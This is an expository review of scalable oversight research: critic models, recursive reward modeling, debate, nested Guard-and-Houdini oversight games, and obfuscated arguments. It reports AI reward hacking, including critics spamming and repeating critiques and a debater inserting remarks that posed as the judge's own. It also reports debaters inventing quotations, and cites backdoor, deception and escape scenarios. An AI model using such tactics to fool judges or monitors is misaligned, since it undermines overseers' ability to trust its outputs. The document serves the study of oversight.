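A list of known flaws is rarely complete. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures cover different selections of answers, but they suggest that people overlook many flaws that a critic could find.

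How much this matters depends on the scoring method. CriticGPT's raters could reward a critique for finding a bug other than the inserted one, because they also rated comprehensiveness and overall helpfulness. But they then had to decide for themselves whether that bug was real, which the inserted bug was meant to avoid. FindTheFlaws gives no credit for an unlisted flaw. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may favour certain descriptions of an error, and they recommend using several annotators and carefully validating their work. MetaCritique gives credit for an unlisted flaw in its precision score but not in its recall score. Sun and colleagues accept that recall is unsuitable for creative tasks, where nobody could collect every valid criticism.

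### Planted and natural flaws

A critic can also become good at finding the kinds of flaws people plant. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT left out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural bugs that people had already caught. Neither set is a fair sample of the bugs models produce. Contractors chose the inserted bugs partly because a critic sometimes missed them, and the natural set leaves out every bug that people missed.

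McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that planted bugs differ from natural ones. Their best evidence that this doesn't invalidate their approach is that CriticGPT had better precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. They suggest training models to plant bugs that look more like a model's own mistakes. Recchia and colleagues similarly hope that future collections will contain errors closer to those that adversarial training would produce.

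A harder test gave worse results. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that had passed its tests and one that had failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The researchers generated many solutions to find pairs this difficult but only one critique of each solution, and they suspect that the critic needed more computing power.

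### Who can plant or recognise a flaw

Someone still has to understand the work well enough to know that a supposed flaw is real. This is easier when they plant the flaw themselves, because they start with an answer that seems correct and know exactly what they changed. But the change might be harmless, or the original answer might already have been wrong.

Even experts can struggle to identify naturally occurring flaws. The clinicians who annotated FindTheFlaws spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question and could look things up online, but for 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the official key. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians or the key were wrong, or whether British and American medical standards differed, so they left these questions out of their results. This makes the remaining standard more reliable but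 removes many of the questions on which people most need help.

Having models plant the flaws saves labour, but the flaws still need to be checked. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert bugs into programs and used existing test cases to confirm that each altered program failed. Mathematical solutions had no such tests, so people had to review every alteration. Only 95 of 187 questions with detailed solutions were kept, because some of the originals contained mistakes, some solutions were too brief to verify, and GPT-4 sometimes failed to introduce a reasonable error.

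Researchers can also use expert labels to train a second model to check critiques, which extends the experts' work to many more answers. For new answers, though, nobody has a list of flaws to compare the second model's verdicts with. McAleese and colleagues regard critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modeling, and they don't know when adding another step would make sense.

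## Recursive reward modeling: critics that help to train critics

Without a list of known flaws, people have to rate new answers themselves, and they can do this reliably only up to some level of task difficulty. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike pointed out that this limit doesn't rise as AI improves. In recursive reward modeling, people rate answers with help from models they have already trained, which is meant to raise the limit.

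### The procedure

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed repeating the usual loop of ratings, reward model and training:

1. People rate the work of a first model, $A_1$, without help, and $A_1$ learns from these ratings.
2. $A_1$ helps people evaluate the work of a second model, $A_2$, which learns from the ratings they give with this help.
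3. $A_2$ helps people evaluate $A_3$, and so on. At step $k$, the helper is $A_{k-1}$.

A helper might summarise long material, solve a small part of the problem or point out flaws. Its task always differs from the one it helps to evaluate. For example, rating a novel takes a long time because somebody has to read all of it. Helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. These tasks are all simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do any of them.

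Training the models one after another is easiest to understand, but Leike and colleagues suspect that training them together would work better, because each helper would then practise on the kind of work it has to evaluate. They also warn against leaving a reward model unchanged while another model trains against it. In one Atari experiment, the score from a fixed reward model kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. Something similar could happen if $A_1$ practised only on clumsy early work and $A_2$ then learned to make mistakes that $A_1$ overlooks.

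### A plan and its largest weakness

Suppose $A_2$ writes a plan for moving a hospital's patient records to a new computer system over a weekend, and $A_1$ has to name the plan's largest weakness. $A_1$ writes, "If the new system fails on Monday, there is no way to go back to the old one." A person first judges this critique by deciding whether the plan lacks a way back and how much that would matter. The person then uses the answer to judge the plan. The first judgment trains $A_1$ and the second trains $A_2$.

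If a plan can only pass or fail, let $\varphi(x,y)$ mean that plan $x$ passes after the person has considered weakness $y$. Training rewards $A_1$ for finding a weakness that makes the plan fail, and $A_2$ for finding a plan that survives all of them:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$$

Leike and colleagues use this formula to compare their method with classes of problems in complexity theory.

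The ratings of $A_2$'s plans depend on critiques from $A_1$, which learned to write critiques from people's ratings of earlier ones. If people can't tell real weaknesses from plausible ones, $A_1$ learns to write plausible critiques, and $A_2$ learns to write plans that withstand plausible objections. The method therefore depends on having a level at which people can rate critiques without help.

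People can check whether the hospital plan has a way back by reading it, but checking that the lack of one is the *largest* weakness is harder, because they would have to search for worse ones. Training helps with this search if serious weaknesses earn higher ratings, because it then pushes $A_1$ towards the most serious ones it can find. But this only works for weaknesses that people recognise as serious once they see them. A fatal flaw that only a database specialist would understand might earn a lower rating than a moderate but obvious one.

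If people can't rate the critiques unaided, another model could help them. Saunders and colleagues suggest treating assistance as its own task and training "critiquers of critiquers". In the hospital example, such a model's critique might be that page 6 of the plan keeps the old system running until Friday, and the person would only have to check page 6. The regress then determines the order of training. Developers go from the plan to its critique, then to the critique of that critique, until they reach something that people can rate unaided. They train a model on that task first and then work back up.

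### What the recursion needs

Leike and colleagues state two conditions for recursive reward modeling to work. For many of the tasks people care about, evaluating a result has to be easier than producing it. Each helper's task also has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate, or the chain of tasks won't reach one that people can rate.

They acknowledge that evaluating an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Anybody can answer a hard yes-or-no question by guessing, but checking the guess may take a lot of work. They argue that evaluation becomes the easier task again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This helps less with the critique "no flaws", because explaining why a long answer has no flaws may mean going through all of it.

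In the climate example from Saunders and colleagues, the chain never reaches easier questions, because the economic questions lead back to the climate. Each helper works on a real part of the problem, but adding helpers only makes the loop longer. People could break the loop by accepting an outside climate forecast, but their ratings would then depend on something nobody in the chain had checked.

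The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if nobody assesses some aspect of the work, training may push that aspect in an undesirable direction. For example, helpers might check the hospital plan's cost, timing and staffing while nobody checks whether patients' allergy records survive the move. One proposed remedy is for $A_2$ to list the aspects that need checking and for $A_1$ to point out what the list leaves out. But this requires another judgment of completeness, which is the hardest part of rating critiques to simplify. The other is to judge the list by real-world results, which is practical only if results arrive soon enough and a failure does little harm.

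### Testing one step

Saunders and colleagues regard their experiments with summaries as a preliminary test of recursive reward modeling with one helper. In an early version, they varied the number of model-written critiques that labelers saw:

| Critiques shown | Flaws found per answer | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

With eight critiques, labelers reported 77% more flaws in about the same time. In the main experiment, where labelers also saw eight critiques, reports of minor flaws increased the most, but reports of serious flaws increased too. With critiques, labelers found flaws in 78% of model-written summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

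On the deliberately misleading summaries, labelers found 0.96 valid critiques per summary with assistance and 0.62 without, according to the writers' check, so they weren't simply accepting more false critiques.

However, the task was not very hard. In OpenAI's announcement of the study, Leike, Wu and Yeh note that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary. The experiment therefore shows that a critic can help people notice more of what they could have found themselves, which is easier than helping them judge work beyond their ability. The critic also learned by imitating human examples, so it was unlikely to write critiques that no labeler would have thought of.

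The experiment also covers only half of the step, because Saunders and colleagues did not train a new summariser on the assisted ratings. They suggest doing so in future work. McAleese and colleagues faced the same problem with CriticGPT. Ideally, they would have trained one chatbot on ratings given with the critic's help and another on ratings given without it, then compared the programs each wrote. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better chatbot. They note that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and consistent errors in ratings can harm training.

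McAleese and colleagues also don't know whether critiques will work for recursive reward modeling at all. They leave open when to add a further step. One natural point would be when people can no longer rate the critic's claims reliably, but noticing this requires ground truth to compare their ratings with, which is scarce on tasks hard enough to need the extra step.

### Longer chains

Several experiments from 2026 test parts of a longer chain. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a small set of human critiques to train a model called MetaCritic, which then helps to train a generative reward model, a second critic that writes a critique before giving its verdict. For each answer, MetaCritic lists the points that a critique should cover and checks whether the reward model's critique covers them. This extends the human standard to answers on which people gave a verdict but no critique.

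*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how this kind of training can go wrong. The researchers first rewarded a critic for covering the points that human critics had made. It learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark performance. They switched to a score that also counts precision, but after longer training the critic began repeating identical critiques. The reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its verdicts fell. They then told the automated rater to check for repetition first. The falling reward for verdicts was a warning sign that might be missing when a chain of critics judges answers nobody can verify.

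Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes would grow from step to step or whether training could dampen them. Two experiments bear on this, although the models in both pass on direct training signals instead of critiques. *Trust Functions* (2026) trained a series of increasingly large models on strategy games, each learning from labels produced by the one before. The largest model scored 39.1 when every model accepted all the labels and 48.2 when a filter removed labels that seemed untrustworthy, which was better than it scored with correct labels.

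*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found no benefit from intermediate steps. Passing an expert model's skill through models of increasing size reached a final accuracy of at most 76.8%, compared with 77.7% when the largest model learned directly from the smallest. Longer chains also ended with slightly lower accuracy than shorter ones. The two methods differ in many ways, but together their results suggest that intermediate steps are worthwhile only if they include some way of removing errors.

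A chain without fresh human judgment can also deteriorate. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on real conference reviews to review papers. They trained the next reviewer on a mix of the model's reviews and real ones, then repeated the process once. They describe the result as a collapse of scientific judgment. Recursive reward modeling should be less vulnerable because people still give the ratings at every level, but this protection weakens if they mostly repeat what their helper tells them.

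*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge in a stack sees only what the previous judge passes on, later judges can't have more information than earlier ones. A person who reads only a helper's report on the hospital plan can't find a problem the report omits. People can avoid this limit by checking the plan itself, though that becomes less practical as plans get longer. The result concerns only information, so a later judge might still reason better about the same text.

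### How many levels to use

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built a mathematical model of longer chains, which they call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step is a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Both have Elo ratings, as chess players do, and a Guard rated $G$ beats a Houdini rated $H$ with probability

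$$p(G,H)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The chain succeeds only if the Guard wins all $n$ games, so its chance of success is the product of the individual chances:

$$p_{\text{win}}(n)=\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}p(G_j,H_j)$$

Using more steps makes each game easier because the two players are closer in ability, but it also adds another game that the Guard can lose. Suppose the final Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The formula then gives these chances of success:

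| Steps | Guard and Houdini equal at the same ability | Guard 400 points ahead at the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

When the Guard has the advantage, four steps are best. The Guard wins each game about 76% of the time, so its chance of winning all four is 33%. When neither side has an advantage, a single step is best and the chance of success is very low.

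To estimate realistic values, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. The Guards tried to identify a hidden enemy in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find malicious behaviour hidden in code, or stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard, and with the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates:

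| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Escape scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap in ability grew. In Mafia, debate and the escape scenario, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, so the best number of steps increased with the gap. In the code game, Houdinis gained more, and two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step for larger gaps.

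These percentages are weak evidence about recursive reward modeling itself. The models played only single steps, and the researchers multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. They also prompted models to be deceptive and did no training between steps, so a defeated Houdini never had to become a trustworthy Guard. Training draws on many ratings, so a Guard could lose one game and training could still produce a safe model. These details matter less to the point about the number of levels, which is that extra levels can't make up for a task that favors the side being checked.

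### How far it could scale

Leike argued in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that as long as evaluation is easier than generation, a person evaluating with a capable assistant has an advantage over a similarly capable model doing the work. For example, a paper for the NeurIPS conference may take over a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet two review committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. That agreement rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, and committees that decided at random in those proportions would agree more than 60% of the time.

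Leike doesn't expect recursive reward modeling to scale indefinitely and argues that it doesn't have to. It only needs to work long enough to supervise AI models that do much of the research on alignment. Those models could then help find a better method. This is a much weaker requirement than supervising arbitrarily capable systems, but people must be able to evaluate alignment research, including research by a model that may be trying to mislead them.

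Leike acknowledges that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate. A malicious model could plant a hidden backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If suspicious code is too dangerous to run, reviewers also lose one of their easiest checks. In that case, rewriting the program from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

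A helper may also fail to explain a flaw that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found that a model's direct estimates of whether summaries had flaws were better for choosing between two summaries than its critiques were, even when people rated the critiques. The difference did not shrink with larger models. Leike finds this worrying, though he considers the difference surprisingly small. If it persists, people will keep approving some work that their helper could have recognised as flawed.

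People also do a smaller share of the work at each higher level. Leike and colleagues expect people to leave more of the details to models as their trust in the models grows. That trust has to come from the lower levels, where people could check more of the work themselves. McAleese and colleagues add that a single critique may be much weaker than a multi-turn exchange, such as a debate, in which models can explain a problem to the judge.

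## Debate: answering critiques until one claim is left to judge

Recursive reward modeling trains a separate helper for each level of the regress, whereas debate fits the levels into one conversation. One model gives an answer, an opposing model criticises it, and the two keep replying to each other for a limited number of turns. Each reply is a critique of the previous critique, and the judge rules only once, after the last turn.

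In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) start from the regress in which "flaws of flaws can have flaws". They propose that two models keep answering each other's critiques until they reach a statement that a person can judge.

### The rules

1. Both models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements.
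4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

A single model can play both sides, which keeps them equally strong. The debates serve as training, and afterwards the model can answer questions without an opponent.

One of the paper's examples is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge would choose Bali if they stopped reading after Bob's first statement, or Alaska if they stopped after the passport objection. The debate should therefore continue until one side has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure much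 earlier.

The models also follow a single line of argument instead of listing the beaches, the temperatures and the prices. Alice would lose by answering "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii", because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska. Arguing this way keeps debates short, but it only makes sense if both models already use their best arguments.

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say experiments must determine whether this holds in any particular setting, but there is an argument for why it should hold under ideal conditions.

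### Working backwards from the last claim

In the hospital plan example, the critic says the plan has no way back to the old system. The planner replies that page 6 provides one, and the judge checks page 6.

Suppose the judge never makes a mistake about a claim this small. If page 6 says what the planner claims, the critique fails. A critic that can foresee this won't bother with the critique and will look for one that the planner cannot answer. If such a critique exists, the critic uses it and the plan loses. A planner that can foresee *that* won't submit the plan in the first place. The only safe plan is one for which every critique has a reply that the judge will accept:

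$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z\; H(q,x,y,z)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $x$ the plan, $y$ the critique and $z$ the reply, and $H$ is true if the judge sides with the planner.

Game theorists call this kind of reasoning backward induction. It works for a debate of any fixed length $n$ if every wrong statement has a correct objection and no correct statement has one:

- The judge is right about statement $n$, so the model that makes it wins exactly when it is correct.
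- If statement $n-1$ is wrong, the opponent can win with a correct objection. If it is correct, every objection to it is wrong, and the judge will reject whichever one the opponent tries.
- The same step then applies to statement $n-2$, and so on back to the answer.

If both sides play optimally, a model wins if its opening answer is correct and loses if it is wrong. The judge never has to rate the intermediate critiques.

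Debate also offers a way around the problem of rating "no flaws". The judge can't confirm directly that a long plan has no flaws, but can infer this when an opponent with a strong incentive to name one fails to do so. If the opponent isn't able to find the plan's flaws, though, its failure to name one isn't evidence that the plan is sound.

The assumption about objections is also strong, because a critique can be true without being serious enough to justify rejecting the answer. The same difficulty arises when an answer rests on several pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

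A debate can also run out of turns before it reaches anything the judge can check. In that case the judge should reward a model for arguing successfully that the question is too hard to settle in the time available. Developers can look for signs that a debate ended too soon by asking for the judge's opinion after every statement. If that opinion still changes back and forth over the last few statements, the debate has not settled the question.

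### One wrong number among 1,024

The argument is easiest to follow when the dispute shrinks at every turn. Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 51,300, when the correct total is 51,200. The judge has the list but no time to add it up.

Alice has to state a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to 51,300. If Alice's total is off by $e$ and the subtotals are off by $e_1$ and $e_2$, then

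$$e = e_1 + e_2$$

Since $e$ is not zero, at least one of the subtotals must be wrong. Bob names a half with a wrong subtotal, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until one number is left:

| Halvings | Numbers in dispute | Alice's claim | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 51,300 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 512 | 25,740 | 25,640 |
| 2 | 256 | 12,910 | 12,810 |
| … | … | … | … |
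| 9 | 2 | 201 | 101 |
| 10 | 1 | 147 | 47 |

The judge looks up the number, sees 47, and rules for Bob. The judge has done ten additions and checked the list once, instead of doing 1,023 additions. In the table, Alice keeps the whole error in one half each time. Spreading it over both halves wouldn't help her, because Bob could then pick either. If Alice's total and subtotals had all been correct, Bob would have had to challenge a correct half ten times in a row, and the judge would have found that the last number matched Alice's claim.

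Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count all the prime numbers below a very large number. No judge could go through a list of all the numbers with up to 100 binary digits, but halving it about 100 times reduces the dispute to whether a single number is prime.

The dispute can shrink even faster. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a method that they call cross-examination, in which one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to one mistake. For the list, Alice would write down all the running totals and Bob would name one that doesn't follow from the total before it. The judge then checks one addition. They prove that if a circuit of $s$ logic gates can do the calculation, the judge has to read at most

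$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits of the debate. For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 23 bits. The proof lets both debaters compute without limit, so it measures how much work they save the judge and not how much they have to do themselves.

### When the honest side can find the wrong part

The halving procedure needs a claim that splits into parts, where the whole is right if every part is. Sums and proofs both have this property. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake, and Bob replies that it follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about one inference simple enough for the judge to check without knowing what the terms mean. Alice can't keep moving her accusation from line to line, because she has committed to where the *first*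 mistake is.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small image experiment that shows how much it matters whether a debater must commit to an answer in advance. Two players, one arguing for the correct digit and one for a wrong digit, saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to a judge, a simple image classifier. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could win if the judge chose any wrong digit. With six pixels chosen at random and no debate, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. The players could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them. Debate about evidence generally depends on the judge seeing evidence that the players can't alter, so there is no point in debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers it.

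Some claims are harder to split this way. In a simulation with random events, Alice could choose the events so that every step is plausible but the final outcome is very unlikely, leaving Bob no faulty step to point to. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open. They are also unsure whether focusing on one consideration works when a judgment combines many of them in a more complicated way than adding them up.

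The honest side also has to know which part is wrong. To be sure of picking a wrong half every time, Bob has to add up about a thousand numbers, which is nearly as much work as finding the total. If exactly one half is wrong each time and Bob guesses, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of following the error all the way down. For the primes, Bob would need an astronomical amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) therefore studies debates that the side with the correct answer can expect to win even with limited computing time. Sometimes, though, a debater can tell that a conclusion is false but not find the faulty step, as happens with obfuscated arguments.

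### A comparison with complexity classes

Irving and colleagues, and later Saunders and colleagues, use complexity theory to estimate how much each extra step adds. They treat the human judge as a computer that can carry out only quick calculations, and ask which yes-or-no questions people could supervise with different kinds of help. "Quick" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The classes form a ladder, the polynomial hierarchy:

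| What people do | Level | Class | Questions it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the task | 0 | P | those that a computer can answer quickly |
| Evaluate answers | 1 | NP | Is there an $x$ that passes a quick check? |
| Evaluate critiques (two-step debate), or evaluate answers with a critic's help (two-step recursive reward modeling) | 2 | $\Sigma_2P$ | Is there an $x$ that passes the check whatever $y$ the opponent picks? |
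| Evaluate critiques of critiques | 3 | $\Sigma_3P$ | Is there an $x$ such that every $y$ has a reply $z$ that passes the check? |
| Judge debates whose length may grow with the question | above all levels | PSPACE | those that a computer can answer with limited memory, however long it takes |

The memory limit for PSPACE is again a fixed power of the question's length. The class includes deciding who can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Every class in the table contains the ones above it, and computer scientists generally believe that each also contains harder problems.

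Two-step debate and two-step recursive reward modeling are on the same level, but in debate people judge only the critique, and that judgment decides whether the answer is accepted. In recursive reward modeling, people read the critique and then judge the answer themselves. Saunders and colleagues also place on level 0 a method that sounds more advanced, in which people repeatedly edit a model's answers. Since people write the improvements, the answers may never be better than what people can produce.

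The comparison assumes that the judge acts like a computer running a fixed procedure, which gives the same verdict on the same claim every time and never gets tired or prefers the more confident speaker. It also assumes that the models can compute anything and that training finds the best possible play. Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. They worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion. If the judge starts out believing Alice's false claim, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both models accept but the judge doesn't. They suspect that debate works if the judge is reliable enough, but they don't know whether people are.

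Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this worry in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single model argued for one of the statements and answered the judge's questions. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but the final accuracy was much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to that of a judge who is always right about the last claim. However, the debates were fixed at three short turns per side, and no rule made the models narrow the dispute to something the judge could check.

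Results were mixed when models acted as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### A test of two-step debate

Saunders and colleagues tested the shortest version of debate, which has an answer and a critique but no reply. They had a model pick the honest summary from a pair by rating critiques. The other summary was deliberately misleading, so they knew the right choice without relying on labelers to spot the flaw.

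Their largest model filled every role. It wrote several critiques of each summary and predicted how likely a person was to call each critique helpful. Each summary's score was the highest of these predictions, and the system chose the summary with the lower score.

This was never as accurate as the model's direct predictions of whether a summary had a flaw, and its accuracy seemed to level off below theirs as the number of critiques grew. Saunders and colleagues conclude that a simple two-step debate would probably work worse on this task than ordinary training on human ratings.

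They give several reasons not to draw strong conclusions from this result. A model trained to predict severity might focus less on nitpicks, and larger models might also do better. The task put debate at a disadvantage, because labelers could judge summaries fairly well without help. Their mistakes probably came from occasional carelessness, and such mistakes average out over a large training set. Debate should be more useful where people repeatedly make the same mistake, since more data won't correct it.

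The lack of a reply may also matter, because when the model wrote a misleading but persuasive critique of an honest summary, the procedure had no step for rebutting it. A third step would have allowed a rebuttal but required another judgment. For a related reason, Saunders and colleagues expect debate to be harder to get started than recursive reward modeling. A debate's outcome depends on one rating of one critique, whereas a person who reads eight critiques can ignore the bad ones.

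### Training the debaters

The test with summaries involved no debate training, but Irving and colleagues expected the benefits to come from training. An early attempt at such training, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used questions about short stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. Judges became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. But because the debaters could read the whole story, some of the gain may come from showing the judge the right passage, which is easier than explaining a flaw in work the judge can already see.

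Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, removed this advantage. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. As Alice, the model wrote a solution. As Bob, it wrote a critique. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct, Alice's reward was the share $r$ of votes in favour, and Bob's was $1-r$. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run:

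| What the reward came from | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, seeing only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, seeing the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critique closed about 45% of the gap, which is only two percentage points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak later in training. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. Alice had learned to insert remarks that posed as the judge's own, and these appeared in almost every solution by the time training was 60% complete. On tasks where nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't tell when to stop training, so avoiding this decline matters more than reaching a slightly higher peak.

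Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a longer exchange helps. They weakened the judge further by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, a critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from Alice helped more. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced a model nearly as accurate as the one the ordinary judge had produced with a critique alone. The rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise found that rebuttals added nothing when they used debate only to judge finished answers.

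The debates were less honest than the theory predicts. Facing the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations. Some of the researchers' prompts told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode them. In early runs without a length limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing very long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They limited critiques to 150 words, which also keeps a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

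Debate training can therefore improve answers without producing trustworthy critiques. This is enough if people only want the answers, but not if they also want the trained critic to advise them, as in recursive reward modeling.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict, whatever it was. Bob improved slowly, although he quickly became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones when that was his only task. This may be partly because a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so a judge who accepts Bob's objection may have to solve the problem to know who won. Unlike the dispute over the 1,024 numbers, this one doesn't shrink to one small claim.

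It is also unclear how much the critic's own training contributes. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment carried out backward induction almost literally. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, more than 50,000 texts, and a weaker judge scored the exchanges. The researchers then worked backwards, favouring the strongest rebuttals, then the critiques that did best against them, and finally the solutions that held up best.

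On programming problems, favouring solutions the judge preferred made accuracy worse, and adding critiques corrected this. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Favouring the strongest critiques over ordinary ones made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that wasn't trained alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because training gives a model many more chances to find what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main experiments, and suspects that a stronger critic would matter once training had produced solutions that could get past an ordinary one.

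## Arguments in which nobody can find the faulty step

Bob could win the dispute over 1,024 numbers only because he could work out which half was wrong. An honest critic can't do this with an obfuscated argument, because nobody can find the faulty step, including the person who made the argument.

### Debates about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of judges who could not solve them. The researchers accepted only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

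Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters avoided precise answers, the researchers required both sides to list explicit claims and continued the debate on one of them. When debaters changed what their words meant halfway through, the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

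This evidence comes from a small group of people who were still working out the rules. When asked, Barnes said the group had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### Building an obfuscated argument

Alice can make a faulty argument without knowing where it goes wrong. To defend an answer, she picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim must also be substantial enough to help her case if it is false and she is allowed to assume it. She then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, she either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

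Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Suppose $F$ is false, and $A$ is a statement that neither debater can evaluate. Alice claims $A$ and also claims $A\Rightarrow F$ ("if $A$, then $F$"). Together these imply $F$. Exactly one of them is false, but to say which, Bob would have to know whether $A$ is true. Alice then splits both claims again, using two more statements, $B$ and $C$, that neither debater can evaluate:

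| Alice's claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| $B\Rightarrow A$ | $A$ is false and $B$ is true |
| $(B\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow A$ | $A$ is false and $B$ is false |
| $C\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F)$ | $A$ is true and $C$ is true |
| $(C\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F))\Rightarrow(A\Rightarrow F)$ | $A$ is true and $C$ is false |

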